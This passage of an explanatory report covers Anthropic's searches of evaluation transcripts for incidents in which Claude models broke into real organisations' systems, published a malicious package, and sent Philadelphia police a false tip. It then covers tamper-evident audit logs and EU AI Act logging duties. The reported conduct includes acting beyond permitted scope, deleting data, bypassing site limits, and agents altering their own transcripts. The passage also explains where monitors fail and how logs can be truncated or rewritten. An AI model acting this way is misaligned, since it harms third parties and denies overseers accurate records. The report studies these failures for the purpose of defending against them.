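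This temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in August that retention was essential. Until an eligible customer moves to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic cannot search that customer's past prompts for attacks spread over several sessions. Anthropic may have judged that vetted companies using Claude internally posed less risk, or it may have accepted weaker detection for a few months to keep their business. On Bedrock, the arrangement runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS plans to retain these customers' traffic for up to 30 days as well.

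## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for missed incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts of its own tests for attacks by Claude that nobody had noticed. It keeps these transcripts, so it can search them later, which it can't do with customer prompts that it never kept. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude had broken into the computers of real organisations.

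This traffic came from Anthropic's tests of what its models could do, not from customers. To measure that, Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in the released versions.

### The July review

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents.

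All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text, came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and attacked that company instead. It did this in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's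 database. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. The two it initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from the July review.

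### Why the review missed a fourth incident

The July review covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

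Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abort the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other routes to the target and found the open connection. It then entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

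A simple rule that flags repeated attempts to quit might have caught this run, since a task is probably broken if a model tries to quit eight times, whatever the model does next.

The July search seems to have failed because its list of transcripts was incomplete. The evidence was in Anthropic's archive, but no one had looked at it. Such a gap is hard to notice because a search's results cover only the transcripts it opened. A company that lets an agent assemble the list should check it against a separate count, such as the number of runs in its billing records.

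### The two-stage search

Anthropic's second search, described in its report of 9 September, covered roughly 481 million transcripts and no longer relied on beliefs about which runs had been online. The transcripts included all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The first stage scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9 percent. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

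As at hireEZ, the cheap first check saves a lot of work, since Claude would otherwise have had to review 52 times as many transcripts. The first stage can raise many false alarms but must miss very few incidents, because nobody looks again at the transcripts it passes over.

A search for addresses can miss a run if none appears in the transcript's text. A command that installs a package by name may reach the internet without printing an address, and an address may be in a screenshot or in output that the logging software cut short. Network logs would help in these cases because they record the connections themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

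The second stage is harder because Claude has to work out from the transcript whether a machine was real and whether the model had permission to attack it, and the designers of these exercises try to make fictional machines look real. The transcripts are also long. The seven runs behind the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and one contained more than 2,000 actions. In the January run, only 1 percent of the passages of written reasoning mentioned that the target might be an unrelated third party.

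If seven of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts contained a serious intrusion, the base rate was about one in 1.3 million. If Claude had wrongly escalated even 0.1 percent of the flagged transcripts, people would have had 9,200 to read. Anthropic's summary of the search doesn't give the number that people read.

Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search works. If the search catches each incident independently with probability $r$, it catches all four with probability $r^4$, so a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. A better test would be to plant 100 invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it found all 100, Anthropic could be reasonably confident that the search catches at least 97 percent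 of incidents like those.

The archive of 481 million transcripts also probably leaves out tests that outside organisations run on their own systems, since Anthropic treats an incident from one such test separately. The UK AI Security Institute reported that incident on 4 August, saying that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing.

A search also depends on intact transcripts. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done, but some transcripts were altered in the Hugging Face incident.

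### How long detection took

The July report dates the earliest of its three incidents only to April, so the table gives the range of delays consistent with the published dates. The table also includes a false tip to the police, which Anthropic disclosed in October.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | April 2026 or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |
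| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | April 2026 or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |
| Research model breaks into a company's application | April 2026 or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's systems | January 2026 | August | 182 to 242 days |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | At most 81 days |

At least one of the July incidents went undetected for 85 days or more. Once Anthropic began looking, it found all three by the following day, so searching took up very little of the delay.

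Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The post doesn't give the sample size. A random sample of 1 percent would have about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and a sample of 10 percent would have a 52 percent chance. The automated review would still have to identify the run as an incident.

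### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures (roughly, failures to make a model behave as its makers intend). It relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

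Anthropic changed its view after running experiments on the stored transcripts. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably did. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1 percent of them as signs of the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

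Anthropic also revised a more encouraging finding from July. It had taken some comfort from the fact that the research model stopped once it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point in the transcript, the model stopped in only about 5.5 percent of the re-runs. Someone with only the original transcript could easily have concluded that the model would stop again in the same situation.

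An investigator therefore needs the full transcript, and may also need access to the version of the model that produced it. The written reasoning is worth keeping, but it is weak evidence of why a model acted. Anthropic also had to correct basic facts in the September report a day after publishing it. It had written that the package was on PyPI for about 90 minutes, but the correct figure was less than an hour. It had also written that the research model entered several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and entered only one.

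### Replaying the incidents through the monitors

Anthropic then ran the stored transcripts through its monitors to test which would have caught the first three incidents. It left out the January incident.

The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. At that point they had processed only the instructions, which openly describe an offensive exercise. These classifiers would have stopped a released model before it attacked anyone, but they would also have stopped every legitimate run of the same exercise. Anthropic leaves the classifiers off during cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

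Anthropic also scored Claude's actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many before Claude had reached the internet. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so these classifiers would have prevented the harm. But they wouldn't have helped an analyst work out which of 141,006 runs had affected a real company, because attacks on fictional machines also trigger them.

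Another monitor, part of the auto mode in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, checks actions before they run. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic counts this as catching two of the three incidents. The monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would have missed one of the three, because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its own situation.

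Anthropic says the blocking monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch this behaviour. But it designed them with these incidents in mind, so the replay doesn't show how well they would handle an unfamiliar one.

A replay also can't fully show what happens after a block, because the stored transcript continues as if nothing had stopped the model. Anthropic let the models continue from some of the points where auto mode would have intervened. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. These limited tests required the content of each run.

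### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four intrusions and says they had minimal effect.

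The sensitive form was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

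Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, so a monitor that only checked Claude's actions against them might well have let the tip through.

Anthropic's July review would not have found the tip, because it covered only cybersecurity evaluations. The first stage of the wider search would have helped little, because a web address is suspicious in an exercise that is supposed to be offline but appears in every transcript of a test that consists of visiting web pages. Only the second stage could have singled out the tip, and only if Claude recognised that an ordinary-looking message in a form was the problem.

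The police also had a record of the tip, but their system had marked it as spam and they never passed it to investigators. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Counted from the date of the tip, the delay was 81 days. Regardless of what the law required, the police had a practical reason to want to know sooner, because a false lead can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person.

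### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly accesses the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents.

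Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules. They should check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and state in the prompt which systems the model may access. A monitor should track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and should be given the permitted scope so that it can end a run that goes beyond it. Giving the monitor this scope would help with the main weakness of the cybersecurity classifiers in the replay, which could detect an attack but lacked the information to determine whether the target was part of the exercise.

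In October, Anthropic went further and turned off live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like the false tip. Anthropic evidently didn't yet trust its monitoring to catch a model misusing a website it was allowed to visit, though the tip predates the August changes and so isn't evidence that they failed.

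### METR's independent review

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. The company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four intrusions. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which matters because Anthropic's first search looked in too few places. METR can also speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

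A news search in early December 2026 found no published METR report on these incidents. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that, for safety reviews, METR researchers were getting the same level of access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff. It is unclear whether that access is part of the same investigation.

METR also tests agents, and in August it said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

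### From test transcripts to customer traffic

Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to Anthropic's customers, because in these runs Anthropic had told Claude to attack something, removed the safeguards that would have stopped it, and unknowingly left it connected to the internet. Customers' agents also have internet access, often on purpose, but the released models they use have classifiers that block this kind of attack. The October cases are closer to ordinary use because they include browsing and internal work, but they don't show how often customers' agents misuse websites.

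The search method is more transferable, with some changes. Suppose the hiring firm wants to know whether its assistant has ever contacted a website it shouldn't have. Searching for web addresses would flag nearly all of its transcripts, since many candidates link to their profiles in their CVs. The firm would do better to search its network log for connections to sites that aren't on an approved list, then have a model read only the matching transcripts.

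The firm would also have to find the problem itself, or at least not rely on the other party to report it. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police had filed the tip as spam.

Retention is the biggest obstacle. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcript. Under its 30-day rule for business customers, it would normally have deleted an unflagged January conversation by early March. The EU AI Act's six-month retention period would also have been too short if Anthropic had deleted its logs as soon as the period ended, because even a log from January 31 would have been gone by August 1.

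## A tamper-evident audit trail for language models

A company can keep its transcripts for years and still be unable to show that nobody has changed them. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident trail and provide an open-source library that implements part of it. The Brown University researchers want an organisation to be able to reconstruct what changed in its system, when, and who authorised it.

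### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. The capture layer is a set of emitters, small pieces of software that engineers attach to tools they already use. One emitter writes a record when the company starts fine-tuning a model (training it further on the company's own data). Others write one when a new version goes live or a safety filter blocks a request. The store layer adds each record to the end of a single sequence and uses a hash to link it to the previous record. In the use layer, an auditor checks those links, filters the records by model or date, and exports the relevant ones.

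Every record contains an event identifier, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A free-form field holds the details. Two hashes link the record to the sequence, and a signature is optional. The shared identifiers let an auditor connect a training run recorded by one tool to a release recorded by another.

People also write three kinds of record. An approval authorises an action, such as putting a model into use. A risk waiver allows a departure from a normal control, within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that a licence covers the training data. Each record includes the name of the person responsible and their reasons.

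Engineering tools usually record technical changes, but approvals may be in emails or support tickets. When both are recorded in one sequence, an auditor can see whether a model went live before or after someone approved it. A company could also require an approval record before every deployment record, so that a missing approval is easy to notice.

The library's approval tool asks for the decision owner's name. Without that person's signature, the record shows only that someone with access to the tool entered the name. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a similar system built for AI agents, recommends a signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

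### Investigating a bank's chatbot

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented bank that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. A committee approves the model and the training data, and the bank releases the chatbot to some customers. Months later, a customer follows the chatbot's advice, and the bank's underwriters tell them the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income and risk profile.

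| What the bank needs to know | Where to look in the trail |
|---|---|
| Which data and tests lay behind this version of the model? | Fine-tuning and evaluation records |
| Was this version live for the customer's group at the time? | Deployment and rollout records |
| Which prompt template and settings did it use? | Configuration records |
| Who approved the release, and with what exceptions? | Approvals and risk waivers |

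These records establish the order of events but not why the chatbot recommended that mortgage. They may not contain the recommendation itself, because by default the library's emitter for live traffic stores hashes of the request and response, with an optional short preview. The bank would need to get the full conversation from another store.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that the record types are also better suited to recording a model's development than an agent's actions. This matters little for a chatbot that only answers questions, but if a hiring assistant can write scores to an applicant database, its operator would have to add records for tool calls, retries and tasks passed to other agents.

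The library is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no field trial, so it provides no evidence that auditors would find the trail easier to use than scattered records, or that busy staff would record their waivers. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how people use such trails in practice.

### A chain of three records

Suppose the bank's trail starts with the three records below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

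| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee approves model 3 for a pilot | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Waiver: pilot may run without a final test until 31 March | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Model 3 goes live for pilot customers | 7c09 | e2b6 |

The library computes each record's hash from its content and the previous hash. If $c_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of text, then

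$$h_i = H(c_i \parallel h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = \text{GENESIS}.$$

Suppose someone changes the waiver's end date to 30 June. An auditor who replays the chain gets a41f for record 1, as expected, but 51d8 instead of 7c09 for record 2. Because the hash of record 3 is computed from the hash of record 2, it doesn't match either, and neither does any later hash. The library's verifier reports the position of the first mismatch.

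The editor could replace record 2's stored hash with 51d8, but record 3 would still contain 7c09 as the previous hash. To hide the change, the editor would have to recompute the hashes in every later record.

Hash chains work well against people who can't rewrite the whole chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a similar trail for data processing, reports 2,000 tests in which a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted records. The check caught every change, as expected from the mathematics.

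Anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the chain so that the verifier finds no errors, because the hash function is public and needs no secret key. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds to write each chained record, so rebuilding a million-record chain would take under a minute.

### Cutting off the newest records

Replaying the chain does not reveal that records have been deleted from the end, although Ojewale and colleagues say auditors can use it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail since it was written. If someone deletes record 3, the last of the three records, record 1 still gives a41f and record 2 still gives 7c09. The verifier therefore reports two valid records, even though the evidence that the model went live is gone.

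Deleting record 1 or 2 would leave a later record whose previous hash matches no remaining record, but deleting the last record leaves no such mismatch. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, explains that any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its last records removed looks like one that never had them. Ojewale and colleagues add that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", which doesn't help if someone has removed records from that log.

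Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness in a test. They edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and a plain hash chain revealed the changes at every position except the end of the log. This is a serious gap, because someone who has just done something wrong will often want to remove the newest records.

*BioFirewall* remedies this by keeping the latest hash and the number of records separately from the log. If an outside auditor already holds "three records, latest hash e2b6", the bank can't pass off a two-record log as complete.

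### Signatures, write-once storage and outside time-stamping

Ojewale and colleagues suggest three stronger protections, although their library uses only the hash chain.

Creating a digital signature requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who has access to the log but not the key can't sign a rewritten chain, but the bank can if it holds the key. Signatures on individual records also don't reveal that records have been removed from the end of the log, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

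Once a record reaches write-once storage, nobody can change or delete it until a set date, provided that the bank's administrators can't switch off the protection. The auditor should read the records directly from that store, because the bank could otherwise export a doctored copy.

With outside time-stamping, the bank regularly sends its latest hash to an independent authority, which signs it together with the time without seeing the records. If the bank later rewrites the chain, the new hash won't match the stamped one. But the bank can still rewrite anything added since the last stamp. If it holds the only copies of the stamps, it can also discard the latest one along with the records it covers, so an outsider should keep a copy of each stamp. *QCIVET* (2026), a paper on quantum-computing pipelines, lists public logs and blockchains as alternatives to a time-stamping authority.

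| Problem | Signatures | Write-once storage | Outside time-stamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone recomputes the whole chain | Reveal it unless that person has the key | Prevents it until the retention date | Reveals it for records before the last stamp |
| Someone cuts off the newest records | Don't reveal it | Prevents it for records already in the store | Reveals it up to the last stamp an outsider holds |
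| A record was false when written | No help | No help | No help |
| Nobody recorded the event | No help | No help | No help |

Protection against deletion can conflict with privacy. In the Brown design, each hash covers the details field, so removing a customer's name from an old record would break the chain just as tampering would. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and erasing it without deleting the record, which leaves the chain intact.

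Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content outside the chain and can make it unreadable by destroying the encryption keys. They have to destroy the key for a whole batch, because anyone who has it can regenerate the keys for individual records. Whether this counts as erasure under the EU's data protection law depends partly on what the remaining metadata reveals.

### The cost of protection

Ojewale and colleagues describe their library's overhead as modest but give no measurements. The delays other researchers have measured in similar systems are small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer.

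The full system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also closed a batch and signed a summary of it. At a million requests a day with one event each, the system would store about half a gigabyte a day. The measurements come from one computer and mostly simulated events.

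In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured a median of under 1.3 milliseconds per action for a log kept by a component that also checks an agent's permissions. Someone with full control of the machine could still rebuild that log. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a layer that checks each tool call against a policy and writes a signed, chained record. Most of these systems do more than keep a log, so the figures don't show which logging method is fastest.

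Publishing hashes outside the company takes time and costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues combined the hashes of every 100 events into one hash and published that on a blockchain. They estimated that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the log. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95. These prices assume particular network fees, which fluctuate.

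A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for an internal audit, and a time-stamping authority or public log may be better when two companies already agree on whom to trust. They see a use for a blockchain in disputes between companies that have no agreed intermediary. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe any of these methods.

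Publishing the log's hashes externally also helps auditors detect an operator who keeps two valid chains with different histories and shows each auditor a different one. Checking a single chain can't reveal this. In the researchers' tests, only the version with published hashes exposed the second chain.

### False and missing records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when a record is false from the start. They added a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an AI agent, carries out its tool calls and writes its log. They also altered the harness to log falsely in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and adding a sentence the model had never written in the other half. The chain passed verification in all 28.

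Records can also go missing without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, 19 of 28 runs with one model had incomplete records, though nothing in them looked wrong.

Ordinary software faults can have the same effect. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66 percent of records silently disappeared when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did. In the Brown library, training scripts, a web service and the approval tool can all write to one file, so an operator should test for lost records before relying on the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all events through a single writer.

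Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and gave them to people and AI models to check. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, identified 37 percent of the altered records. One AI model identified 85 percent but also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones.

The logged system may interfere with its own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, the agents being logged had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. The software that captures events therefore has to run where the logged system can't reach it, because protecting the log after it is written is too late if the records are already false.

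### A second record from outside

Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started, and the files it changed. A script then compared the two records. Anything only in the outside record was an omission by the harness, and anything only in the harness's record was an addition or a change.

In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In 11 runs, the harness falsely told the model that a failed software test had passed, and the log of messages contained the same lie. The comparison exposed the lie in all 11 because the log of programs showed that the test had failed.

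The method assumes that the harness can't bypass the outside logger and that whoever runs the logger is honest. To check the second assumption, the researchers retrieved the model company's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside record exactly. A customer whose contract requires zero data retention to keep its prompts confidential may have no such copies, and so no independent way to check the logger.

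None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Operators would have to add such a record, although they may already have a suitable one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server delivered four from the agent's account.

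The fourth email shows that the agent's log alone isn't enough to establish whether the agent followed the rule. It doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, because a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that an auditor can't distinguish an honest firm from a dishonest one if the firm could have left an unapproved email out of its log without changing any independent record. The firm can't prove its claim with approved emails from its own log, however many there are, although a single unapproved email would disprove it.

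A recorded click on "approve" may not be enough either. In another part of the example, the agent's chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's name, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching entry. The firm's policy requires permission from that server for the specific recipient and attachment, so the email broke the policy even if someone did click. Zhao and colleagues made up the example for teaching and haven't tested the method.

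In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the services an agent uses should sign the records. For example, a payment service would sign a receipt for each request it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the log. An agent that avoided participating services would leave no receipts. No service had adopted the design when Figuera published it in May 2026.

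The bank in the Brown example wouldn't have to wait for such a system. It could compare its trail with its cloud host's record of deployments, and its approvals with the sign-in records of the people named in them. If the host's record lists a deployment that the trail lacks, the bank has found a missing entry that replaying the hash chain would not reveal.

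## The EU AI Act's logging duties, applied to a hiring assistant

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require high-risk hiring assistants to have automatic logging. Companies that control the logs will have to keep them for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what an entry must contain. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the blocked CV with the hidden line needs an entry.

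### Recording, keeping and monitoring

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and supporting the deployer's own monitoring of the system in use.

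The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the Act). Suppose the model company replaces the model behind the hiring assistant, and the new one leaves part-time jobs out of its summaries. Unless the log records the model version, the hiring firm may be unable to tell when the problem began.

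Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months is therefore the minimum time to keep logs, and a hiring system may need to keep them longer. In France, for example, a person can sue over discrimination for up to five years after discovering it. If a candidate sued in the third year, a company that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted them.

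The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the employer to monitor the assistant in line with the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the assistant. A serious incident triggers separate reporting duties.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, to check that the system still complies. As the appliedAI Institute notes, this links the provider's responsibilities to the deployer's. A recruiter may notice that the assistant keeps omitting foreign degrees, while the hiring firm's log shows only completed summaries, so the firm needs a way for the recruiter to report the problem.

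| Article | Who | Duty | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record relevant events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system in use | While using it |
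| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance | The system's lifetime |

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the logs and the technical documentation as separate duties, though people sometimes confuse them. The documentation describes how the provider designed and tested the system, and it includes the test logs, so the provider has to keep those for ten years. In 2035 a regulator could still read how the hidden-text check performed on test CVs in 2028, but the record of which real candidates it blocked could have been gone for years.

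A bank or other financial firm subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documents it already keeps under financial services law. It meets the general duty to monitor the system by following those governance rules. The Act doesn't limit these provisions to financial uses such as credit scoring, so they seem to cover a bank that uses the assistant to hire staff. They may also affect how long the bank must keep the logs.

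### The field list for biometric identification

Article 12(3) lists specific fields, but compliance guides often apply them to the wrong systems. In the guide for its own products, BAUER GROUP says automatic logging "must cover" a version of the list. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* presents similar fields as mandatory under Article 12(2), which contains no such list.

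The list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a station's cameras with a police watchlist. For each use, the system must be able to record:

- when the use started and ended
- which reference database it checked
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

These fields make sense for a watchlist. The last one exists because Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hiring assistant has no watchlist and produces no such matches. A firm that copied the list could follow it completely and still fail to record the blocked CV's score, threshold and detector version.

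The list still helps interpret the rest of Article 12 because it shows that the legislators could specify input data when they wanted it recorded. This weakens any claim that the article requires every hiring system to store full CVs.

### Which hiring tools are high-risk

These duties apply only if the assistant is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems meant to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. An assistant that ranks applicants clearly belongs on that list, but one that only summarises their CVs is harder to classify.

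The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. The hiring firm could argue that a summary is preparatory, since a recruiter still decides whom to interview. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, according to CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work from their personal data. Describing a candidate as a "strong seller, weak manager" looks like such an evaluation, though "ten years in sales" is probably just a summary.

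The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that, under the draft, a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes the final choice. A recruiter with 400 applicants may read only the assistant's summaries, so the assistant would have a lot of influence over the decision. It also keeps some CVs from being summarised, which is arguably a way of filtering applications. The hiring firm would therefore take a considerable risk by relying on the exemption.

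A firm that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before launch and register the system. National authorities can ask to see this written assessment, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act. The firm would then have no logging duty under Article 12, so providers initially decide for themselves whether the law requires a log.

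The draft guidelines cover only classification. The Omnibus also provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets no deadline for them. Those guidelines would cover what to log and what deployers must keep.

### When a general chatbot falls outside

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general chatbot sold for writing and answering questions isn't a recruitment system merely because some users paste CVs into it. Articles 12, 19, 26 and 72 don't apply when a recruiter asks the chatbot to make a rejection letter more polite, or when someone uses it to improve their own CV.

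Suppose instead that an employer tells its recruiters to give the chatbot 200 CVs and ask for the best ten. Article 25 treats a company as a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The employer would then take over the provider's duties, including building in suitable logging, for a product it didn't design and can't modify.

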